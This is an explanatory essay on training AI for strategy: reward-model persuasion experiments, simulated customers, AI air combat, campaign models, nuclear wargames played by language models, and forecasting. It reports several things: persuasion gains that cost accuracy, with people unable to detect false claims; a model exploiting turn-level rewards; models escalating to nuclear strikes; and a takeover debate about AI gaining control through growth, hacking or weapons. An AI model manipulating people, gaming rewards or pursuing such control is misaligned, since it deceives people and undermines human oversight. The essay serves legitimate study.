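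The second used a reward model, which predicts the reward an attempt would earn. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the dialogue so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most.

Choosing replies this way made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. One small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Imitating successful dialogues added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison between imitation and learning from outcomes is fairly direct, and imitation did worse. A dialogue may have succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, but a model trained to imitate successful dialogues copies it anyway. A reward model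 can also learn from conversations that failed.

The gain on leading models was only about 0.63 points. The formula for choosing the best of several random candidates suggests a reason. If the true effects of 12 replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the predictions have a correlation of *r* with them, then

expected gain from choosing the best of 12 ≈ 1.63 × *r* × *s*

If the replies are very similar, *s* is small and even perfect predictions add little. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that leading models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from.

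The method also stopped after one round. It changed which replies people saw, but it did not train the persuading model on the results and then measure reactions to the model's new attempts. AlphaZero became strong at chess through many rounds of play and training. The gain of 2.32 points is therefore weak evidence of what hundreds of rounds could achieve.

Hundreds of rounds would be affordable. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, small language models needed up to 500 rounds of 256 attempts to learn decimal sums. The same number of 14-minute conversations (128,000) would cost about £360,000 at the £12 an hour that participants received in the 2026 experiments, and would take about five days with 256 running at a time. Human reactions are much noisier than answers to sums, so persuasion might need many times more conversations, but a large company or a government could pay for those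 too.

Some companies already have sales conversations to train on. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million real commercial conversations. A five-month trial on 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of the site. Javo turned 21.6% more of the visitors who engaged with it into customers than a leading general-purpose model did. It only matched human sales staff, with conversion rates of 11.26% and 11.20%, but at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. Javo's gain over the general-purpose model could come from imitating good salespeople as well as from learning what makes customers buy.

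### What human reactions fail to penalise

In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in open models by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9 points. Prompts had a larger effect. A newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information and 78% of the time with other prompts.

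The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent facts, it did not become more persuasive. But the reward did not penalize falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. People's reactions are therefore nearly useless for verifying honesty, and a developer who wanted a persuasive and truthful system would have to add a separate fact-check to the reward.

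### Training against simulated people

Simulated people would remove the cost of recruiting participants and let the AI being trained restart any conversation. The usual method is to give a language model a description of a person, such as a sceptical customer, and have it answer as that person would.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in this way on 1,800 scenarios about topics such as health, money and work. A larger model played the person to be persuaded, who had a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. A conversation earned 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A model grader could add or subtract up to 2 more points based on its assessment of the strategy.

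A score at the end does not show which remark helped. After every turn, the program therefore put three yes/no questions to a copy of the simulated person, including whether it had become more open to the proposal. It subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" and averaged the results to get a belief score *B* between −1 and 1. Each turn then earned

reward for the turn = (new *B* − old *B*) / 2

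For example, a remark that raised *B* from −0.4 to 0.2 earned 0.3. A real person could answer such questions too, but asking them would interrupt the conversation and might change its course.

In 120 new scenarios, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model. The trained model also outperformed the other models when two other language models played the person. But when Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the turn-by-turn rewards, full acceptance fell to 30.0%. The model still made the simulated person more favourable but got a decision less often, which is a mild form of reward exploitation.

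Two other studies found smaller gains. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model against a simulated listener. Training raised the model's average effect over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan trained a sales agent against simulated customers. The agent made a sale in 24.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.2% after imitation alone.

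None of these gains was measured on real people. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results transfer to people. Cheng and You had 45 people check whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable, but the trained model did not try to persuade them. Yang and colleagues measured their improvement on simulated customers.

The closest real test used a different kind of training. Li, Xiang and colleagues (*One Model, Multiple Goals*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a sales agent for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and tried it on real customers for 14 days. The agent increased sales by 16.5% over the previous system and achieved about 60% of the extra sales that human agents do. But its rewards came from model graders and comparisons with reference answers, which measured whether replies were accurate, natural and relevant, not whether anyone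 bought anything. The trial is therefore evidence that better conversation can sell more, but not evidence about whether practice on simulated customers helps.

### Customers who never walk away

A simulated person is useful for training mainly if the arguments that persuade it also persuade real people, and a simulation can sound realistic without meeting this condition.

Most simulated users are easier to deal with than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same customer-service problems to an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom complained about mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate people more realistically. The tasks did not involve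 persuasion, and the participants had a goal, so they had no reason to lose interest.

Real customers often lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared this with the customer's actual reply. A second model rated both messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

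The simulator was off by only 0.09 points on average for customers who eventually bought, but it was 0.40 points too favourable for those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, while simulated ones resisted in 13.5%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent trained on such customers would learn to pitch too often and get little practice at noticing when someone is about to leave.

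Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. The simulator then acted less interested, but it still didn't predict which customers would be uninterested. The average error fell to about a fifth, mostly because the simulated future buyers became too reluctant.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. They then had six language models simulate each participant. When given the person's real initial opinion, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias for or against the proposal. Without that information, all six failed this test.

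Even with the right starting point, the models shifted position more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most took neutral positions too often. They also could not predict which comments people would find convincing. This last error may be the worst for training, because a simulator that ranks arguments wrongly rewards the learner for less convincing ones, even if it matches the average change of opinion.

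There is also evidence that the problem depends on the simulator. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones, using real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, often because it disagreed with the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude models responded to challenges much more like real users, but they pushed back too often overall.

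Fitting a simulator to real customers may help further. Yang and colleagues adjusted theirs using 10,000 samples from real conversations, and the language model GPT-4.1 rated it about as highly as human experts (4.897 against 4.885). But a good rating from a language model does not show that the simulated customers buy when real ones would. Regular tests on people could check whether they do, much as a few real flights were used to correct the simulator for the racing drone Swift.

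Liu and colleagues' trained model opened about 80% of its conversations with questions about the other person's concerns. But in the 2025 experiments on real people, models prompted to draw out the person's views before arguing were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The two studies covered different subjects, so asking questions may well help with decisions about one's health and hurt in debates about taxes. Only conversations with real people can show whether this explains the difference.

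### Lasting change, higher stakes and opponents

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

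A system trained on immediate reactions is therefore learning from a proxy for lasting change. Training on lasting change itself would be far slower, since 1,000 successive rounds, each with a ten-month wait, would take more than 800 years. If one tactic's advantage over another fades as much as the overall effect did, detecting it would also take about 46 times as many people. Repeated conversations might make the change last, but the experiments did not test this.

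They also did not test high-stakes decisions. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a real decision, but a much smaller one than choosing a government or handing over a password. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, so an advantage in changing opinions may not carry over to such decisions. Participants had also agreed to be in a paid study, whereas a voter can just leave the conversation. A campaign may gain more from reaching more people than from arguing better with each one.

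Nobody argued the other side in these conversations. In an election or a lawsuit, an opponent can answer the AI's claims or use AI too. If both sides use AI, neither has much of an advantage in volume, so better strategies would matter more. Learning from outcomes could then become more valuable than these experiments suggest, but the learner would face opponents who study its behavior, as the attackers did with KataGo.

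Speech would also reduce the AI's advantage in how much it can say. At a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, a typical reply from the AI would take two minutes to say. People might also respond differently to a voice or a face, although Hackenburg and colleagues point to studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

All the conversations were between two strangers, so they did not test persuasion by a friend or family doctor, who can draw on years of trust, or persuasion of a committee, whose members discuss an argument among themselves after the persuader has left. Building a coalition is harder still, because the parties' interests only partly overlap and a promise that wins over one member may drive away another. A developer would have to observe the whole group to measure the result, so a thousand people would provide only a hundred committees of ten, compared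 with a thousand separate conversations.

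## Military strategy: combat simulators and wargames

A war can last for years, and neither side can fight it again from the start, so armed forces practise with simulators and wargames. A computer can simulate a duel between two aircraft fairly accurately, but a campaign only roughly. A simulation of a crisis between nuclear powers can draw on almost no real outcomes.

### Air combat

In 2019 and 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered AI pilots in simulated duels between F-16 fighters. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the task suited reinforcement learning because the simulator ran much faster than real time, the rules were fixed, and each fight ended with a definite score. A duel is also close to a two-player zero-sum game, so the learner can train against copies of itself. The organisers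 trained their best practice opponents this way, without human input. Each new version fought a pool of earlier ones and joined the pool once it won often enough.

The winning AI, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five straight fights (DARPA, 2020). The pilot never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. An evenly matched pilot would lose all five fights only about 3% of the time, though the AI faced only one pilot. The AI won by shooting at its opponent head-on. *GTRI's lessons learned 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials*, from one of the competing teams, describes this as a difficult manoeuvre that fighter pilots don't typically use. The AI therefore seems to have had better tactics for this contest. Breaking Defense (2020) reports that it also had "superhuman aiming ability".

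The simulator gave the AI the opponent's exact position and movement, which a real aircraft has to work out from sensors that can fail or give false readings. The human pilot's virtual-reality headset showed much the same information, but the pilot had to read it from a display, and fighter pilots don't normally train in virtual reality. A head-on pass in the simulator also carried no risk of a real collision.

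Real flights have since removed some of these doubts. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes AI agents flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The flights are evidence that AI can dogfight safely in a real aircraft, but the Air Force's announcement named no winner, so they don't show whether AI can beat human pilots there.

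*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors or faced uncooperative enemies. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the aircraft has since begun to use such sensors, making 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights in 2026 with an infrared sensor. DARPA has also begun testing AI on F-16s converted from the ordinary fleet (DARPA, 2026).

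Mock dogfights are now routine for AI, and the next step is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. This test matters much more because most air combat now takes place beyond visual range. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) says that the timing of radar use and missile launches becomes critical at that range. Good timing depends on facts that the enemy keeps secret. Suppose a simulator gives enemy missiles a range of 60 km, and the AI learns to turn away at 65 km. If the real range is 80 km, the aircraft could be shot down, and practice in the simulator would never reveal the mistake.

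### Campaign models

A campaign model estimates how whole armies and air forces would wear each other down over days or weeks. Some of the simplest use equations named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester. If the two sides have *A* and *B* units, and each unit destroys *a* or *b* enemy units a day, then

change in *A* per day = −*bB*

change in *B* per day = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle, so side *A* wins if *aA*² is larger than *bB*². If 1,000 units fight 800 equally effective ones to the end, the larger side wins with 600 left. If the smaller side's units are 1.5 times as effective, the larger side still wins, with 200 left. At 1.6 times, the smaller side wins, so a 7% error in estimating effectiveness can reverse the predicted result.

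Larger models add terrain, supplies and air power, and calculate losses and the movement of the front. The Dupuy Institute's *Are They Channeling Trevor Dupuy?* quotes a description of how RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, set the strength of ground units in a wargame about a conflict between NATO and Russia. RAND's analysts scored weapons from tanks to light machine guns, added up the scores for each type of unit, and adjusted the totals for differences in training and supply. Someone has to choose the size of those adjustments, which can matter as much as the number of tanks.

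Davis and Blumenthal, who had both built combat models, argued in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991) that many of the US Defense Department's models lacked a sound empirical basis. They complained that the models typically calculated losses in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes. In wargames based on such models, officers "learned" that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers, because the models understated the effect of surprise and rapid manoeuvre. The models also usually limited the speed of Soviet attacks to what Western officers thought reasonable, even though Soviet plans were more ambitious.

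According to Davis and Blumenthal, the raw ratio of forces has historically been unrelated to who won. A model can explain the outcomes if it accounts for terrain, preparation and differences in fighting effectiveness, but planners may not know these values before a war. A model that explains past battles well can therefore still predict future ones poorly.

An AI trained in such a model would learn the model's errors along with its facts. If the model understates the advantage of surprise, the AI will mass its troops and wait. If the model lets tanks advance without enough fuel, the AI will probably send them forward without it. This is reward exploitation, as with the simulated cars that drove around the traffic light, but here the developers might not notice the problem until a war.

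### Checking a model against past wars

The obvious remedy is to test models on past battles. Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)*, ran one model on battles from the First World War, the Second World War and later conflicts. The first run assumed that both sides fought equally well. Lawrence used its result to estimate how effective each side had been, then put that estimate into a second run. Only the first run tests whether the model can predict a winner, because the second uses information from the battle itself.

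There have been fairly many battles but few wars between modern armies, and each war differs in its weapons, terrain and politics. A model that picks the winner in eight out of ten past wars could just be lucky, since coin tosses would do at least as well about 5% of the time. Its designers also knew who had won. Even a model that passed this test without luck or hindsight might fail to predict the winner of a war fought with new weapons.

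Combat models also lack basic inputs. Most need a rule for when a unit breaks off a fight, but The Dupuy Institute's *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine* identifies only two studies of this question since 1954. Building a campaign model from accurate simulations of small fights might avoid some of the guesswork, but according to a National Academies publication, connecting the two levels is very difficult and few military researchers have tried to do it rigorously.

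These problems have persisted for decades. In 1975, RAND called for a major shift from building models to collecting evidence, and The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) still described the problem as unsolved. Some military analysts disagree, and The Dupuy Institute notes that three of them published a partial rebuttal in 2018. Davis and Blumenthal still saw a use for models. They considered it "flatly impossible" to validate many essential assumptions in detail, and recommended using models to explore possibilities instead of relying on them for answers.

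### Wargames with language models

At the highest level, leaders decide whether to fight and how far to escalate. Armed forces study these decisions with wargames, in which players choose actions and an umpire or a program determines what happens. Language models can now play these games too.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts. The experts formed 21 teams, which advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed Chinese sailors. The models simulated whole teams, including their discussions, in 80 games for each version of the set-up.

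GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts', and GPT-4 only 8. This is a weak standard with so few human teams. If about half of the 21 teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. The models' simulated players also hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. These were early models, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to hold better discussions.

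In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers, for 329 turns across 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a side's choice with a more extreme one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

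| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

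GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a model that looks cautious in one test may not be cautious under different conditions.

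In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a "category error" to read such results as lessons about nuclear strategy, because wargames are meant to study how people decide under pressure, and games between language models provide data only about language models. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They think AI is better used to write scenarios, help players think through an enemy's responses, and analyse the records of games. Payne partly agrees, presenting the study mainly as research on how models reason and calling for simulations to be checked against known human behaviour.

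### Plausible moves and winning moves

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters and lasted five turns. The participants and four outside experts on Russia then assessed how realistic ChatGPT's behaviour had been.

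Experts recognised some of the AI's methods. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations and staged video footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. But the experts found it more measured than Russia's real leaders. It also claimed a safety zone under a maritime treaty that does not provide for one, and offered Poland better terms on gas exports, although Russia does not export gas to Poland.

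ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat, whereas Payne's models made them constantly. The two games used different models and scenarios, but their instructions probably explain part of the difference. Wolfe's prompt included a penalty for escalation, which the report gives as one likely reason for ChatGPT's caution. A designer can therefore make the simulated enemy more or less aggressive by changing the prompt, without learning anything about the real enemy.

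None of these games tests whether a strategy would work in a real crisis. Lamparth and colleagues measured similarity to experts, and Wolfe's reviewers judged plausibility. Payne's games had winners, but the rules defined winning, and a knockout nuclear strike could win a game, so training an AI to win would give it an incentive to launch one.

Rewarding an AI for plans that experts find plausible is a poor way to find new strategies. The experts score each plan without seeing its results, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Before May 1940, most French commanders thought that a large armoured force could not get through the Ardennes forest quickly, so a panel of them would have given a low score to the German plan that defeated France.

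### What AI could gain from cheap campaigns

An imperfect model may still be useful if an AI can run it often enough. AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* describes GenWar Sim, a tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Players describe a plan in plain English, and the tool estimates its result in about a minute, which used to take months. A thousand successive attempts would take about 17 hours at one minute each, and 250 years at three months each. The laboratory says the longer studies are much more detailed, so part of the speed comes from leaving out detail.

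The planner can then look for a plan that works under many different assumptions. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, argues that modellers should take uncertainty seriously from the outset and include "soft" factors such as morale. One cautious rule is to choose the plan with

the highest value of [the lowest chance of success under any of the assumptions]

Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of success if the enemy's morale is low but only 20% if it is high, while plan B has 65% and 55%. The rule selects plan B because its worst case is 55%, compared with 20% for plan A. This resembles domain randomisation for robots, and it makes plans more cautious for the same reason.

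A human staff can examine only a few combinations of assumptions. Ten uncertain factors with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, which 100 computers could run in about ten hours if each run took a minute. AI could therefore do better than a staff at finding the assumptions under which its own side's plan fails. People could then investigate those assumptions, which would be valuable even if nobody trusted the model's estimate of the chance of victory.

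Wars in progress also provide real feedback. In Ukraine, drones film many of their own attacks, so a developer can often find out within minutes whether a drone reached its target. A few hundred comparable attacks with each of two methods are enough to detect a fairly large difference between them. But it may take weeks to see whether the attacks helped to win a battle, and nobody can rerun the war to find out whether a different campaign would have ended it sooner. Davis and Blumenthal similarly expected the 1991 Gulf War to yield a lot of data on air operations and troop movements, but thought the data would be of limited value for the next generation of weapons and that analysts would still need models to interpret it.

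### Enemies who adapt and hide

Unlike the atmosphere, an enemy has good reason to change its behaviour to make a forecast wrong. Suppose an army needs 800 drone attacks to compare two methods and carries out 20 suitable attacks a day, so the comparison takes 40 days. If the enemy changes its jamming equipment every month, the result will apply to equipment no longer in use.

Developers can let the simulated enemy learn too, as in self-play. This prepares the AI for an enemy who makes new choices from the options in the simulator, but not for a secret missile or an unexpected ally. Enemies hide such things in peacetime, and can use decoys to put false information into the data the other side learns from. The attacks on KataGo also showed that an opponent with a copy of a superhuman program can find weaknesses that self-play missed.

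War is also only partly zero-sum. Both sides lose from a nuclear exchange, and each may depend on allies with their own aims, so the guarantee behind self-play in chess and Go does not apply. The right move in a crisis can depend on how a particular leader would interpret it. Kevin Mather, who helps lead the GenWar laboratory, told AFCEA that how well language models can replicate a real adversary is a "much harder question" than how well they can replace human players.

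Once fighting starts, an enemy reveals some of what it was hiding, for example by firing its missiles or switching on its jammers. Much may then depend on how quickly each side learns from the first few battles. An AI with high sample efficiency could have a real advantage, even if years of simulated campaigns had prepared it for a somewhat different war.

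## Political and business strategy: late outcomes and the historical record

Presidents and chief executives, like generals, make few major decisions and cannot go back to try an alternative. They also often wait longer than generals for results. An army soon knows whether it has taken a city, but an education reform or a merger may take ten years to show its effects, and by then much else has changed. If a company expanded abroad in 2019 and failed, the cause may have been a bad plan or the pandemic.

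Suppose one strategist makes the right decision 60% of the time and another 50%. Telling them apart takes nearly 400 decisions by each, or about 39 careers of ten major decisions each. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections since 1789, and lessons from the early ones may not apply to a campaign on social media. In Cotra's terms, the effective horizon length is very long, and waiting for the outcomes adds further delay.

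Historians have described thousands of other decisions, but language models are trained on books that also report how those decisions turned out. A model asked to advise the French government of early 1940 would warn about the Ardennes because its training data describes the German attack there. Training on decisions from the distant past therefore rewards memory at least as much as judgement.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

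Superior intelligence may also help less in strategy than in other fields, as the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* in 2022. They were responding to the fear that an AI with its own long-term goals could take control from people. They pointed out that such an AI would face people who by then had powerful AI tools.

Barak and Edelman start their argument by distinguishing two kinds of work. Other people can judge software, a bridge design or a scientific paper on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its design before construction. Nobody can confidently judge a plan to maximise a company's value over the next decade until the company has carried it out. Even then people may disagree, as they do about Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric. Barak and Edelman call AI systems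 for the first kind of work "short-term" and systems that pursue distant goals "long-term".

AI systems that carry out long plans are harder to train by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 60% of ten-step attempts avoid dead ends, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. A company also cannot return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as AlphaZero could with positions in a board game.

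The next premise is that chaos limits what any forecaster can predict. Detailed weather models beat simple rules for a few days, but further ahead they do little better than the seasonal average. If small errors double every week, a forecaster with information 1,000 times as accurate can predict only about ten weeks further ahead. Barak and Edelman expect economies and politics to behave similarly, so that beyond some point a brilliant analyst predicts no better than a simple rule.

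They also use data on Swedish men's scores in army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

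If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. Leaders are not that far above the mean, even though large companies pay enough to attract almost anyone.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. An AI adviser can explain a proposal, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, by pointing to results that people can check. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it found plans too complicated to explain, like a chess sacrifice that makes sense only to a player who has worked through thousands of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work in an unpredictable world, or that a board would trust them. They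 expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, but the human-led firm would have those abilities too.

### Growth, selection and short plans

The argument from chaos works best for quantities that fluctuate around a stable average, as temperature does. Critics reply that wealth and technology have grown for centuries and are not close to levelling off. An advantage in them can accumulate without anyone seeing far ahead. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 2% a month faster, it will be about 11 times as large as the other after ten years, even if it never plans more than a month ahead.

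A defender of the essay can answer that people already follow simple rules like "keep growing", and that a human-led firm can use AI to follow them better. That is fair, but the conclusion then depends on how much of AI's advantage the firm can get from its tools. If people have to approve every decision, or can't specify precisely what they want, even a small monthly loss will add up.

The Swedish data are also weaker evidence than they look. Leaders need several qualities besides intelligence, such as ambition, charm and luck, and choosing people for all of them lowers the average for each. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.25 with aptitude for leadership, and large companies are run by the most suitable one person in 1,000. Those people would score only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though intelligence helps at every level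 in this example. In practice, heads of larger companies do score higher. A correlation of 0.25 would still mean that other qualities matter more, which is partly Barak and Edelman's point. But no data on people can show how much an intelligence far outside the human range would help.

An AI could also avoid long-term planning, where it has little advantage. It might make money, break into computers or design a weapon, then decide what to do next after seeing the results. Even if Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of grand strategy, they could be wrong that people would keep control. That would depend on whether people's own short-term AI could defend them, and the difficulty of scoring computer defence suggests that having the same tools does not guarantee this.

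Some of the evidence has changed since 2022. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and similarly simple settings, which is no longer true. They also doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, and compared such manipulation to persuading a dog to give up a bone. AI has since out-persuaded expert debaters, although mainly by supplying more information. A computer could also check the first version of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though it was 17 million lines long. The length of a task seems to matter less than how long the learner must wait for a reliable verdict.

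### Practice on recent events

Forecasting is the part of strategy that AI can practise most easily. A leader choosing a plan needs to know how likely a war, a recession or a rival's new product is, and such forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. Waiting for the outcomes would be too slow for training, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out. But a language model's training text ends on a certain date, and later events are still in the future for the model. Developers can therefore ask it to forecast last month's events and score its answers at once.

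The usual score is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the program takes

(forecast probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and adds up the squares. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.42 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.60. Honest probabilities therefore earn the best expected score, although a single result may reward a lucky exaggeration.

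*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this score to train GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model from July 2025. The model forecast 1,028 later events from the prediction market Polymarket, most of them on several dates, which made 3,965 tasks. For each forecast, it could search a news archive only for articles published by that date.

They had to change the standard training method, GRPO. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's forecasts vary around that figure. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the lower forecasts score slightly better. When it does happen, the higher forecasts score much better. With the Brier score, that one large upward correction balances the nine small downward ones. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes all the corrections about the same size, so the forecast drifts towards zero. In experiments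 by Ye and colleagues, models trained with this division became overconfident, though they picked the most likely outcome about as well as before.

Without the division, training reduced the average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 events from March to May 2026. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The share of forecasts that favoured the correct outcome rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Most of the gain came from judging evidence better. When the original and trained models worked from the same articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 better, whereas the articles it found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016.

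The forecasting company Mantic had a similar result with about 10,000 yes/no questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* uses a scale where 100 is perfect foresight and 0 is the score for always answering 50%. Training raised an open OpenAI model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general-purpose models, but further training did not help.

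*Curating the Future* describes how a language model can produce an almost unlimited supply of forecasting questions from daily news. Training on the unfiltered questions made forecasts worse, and only training on carefully selected ones improved them.

In these experiments, training on outcomes made small or middling models forecast about as well as much stronger models that had no special training in forecasting. No model clearly outperformed the best human forecasters. The model of Ye and colleagues still did much worse than the crowd. The probability it gave to the actual outcome was, on a geometric average, about two-thirds of the crowd's.

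### How answers leak into the past

A model can also do well on past questions by looking up the answer. Web pages published after an event may report the result, and even an older page may have a newer headline in its margin. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) proposes a filter that blocks such material before the model sees it. Filters and archives can still leak information. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that eight of 1,024 news summaries contained the market's price at the time of the forecast, or a figure close to it. The price lets the model copy the crowd's estimate, though it does not reveal the result.

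Training questions can also leak answers to test questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the earlier primaries. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have learned about later events that gave away some of the answers. Ye and colleagues avoided this by testing only on events after the training period.

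Putting the questions in date order gives the model little practice at looking far ahead. To train a model on ten-year forecasts with known answers, a developer would need one that had read nothing written since 2016. Even that model would have only one recent decade to learn from, and a single pandemic affected much of what happened in it.

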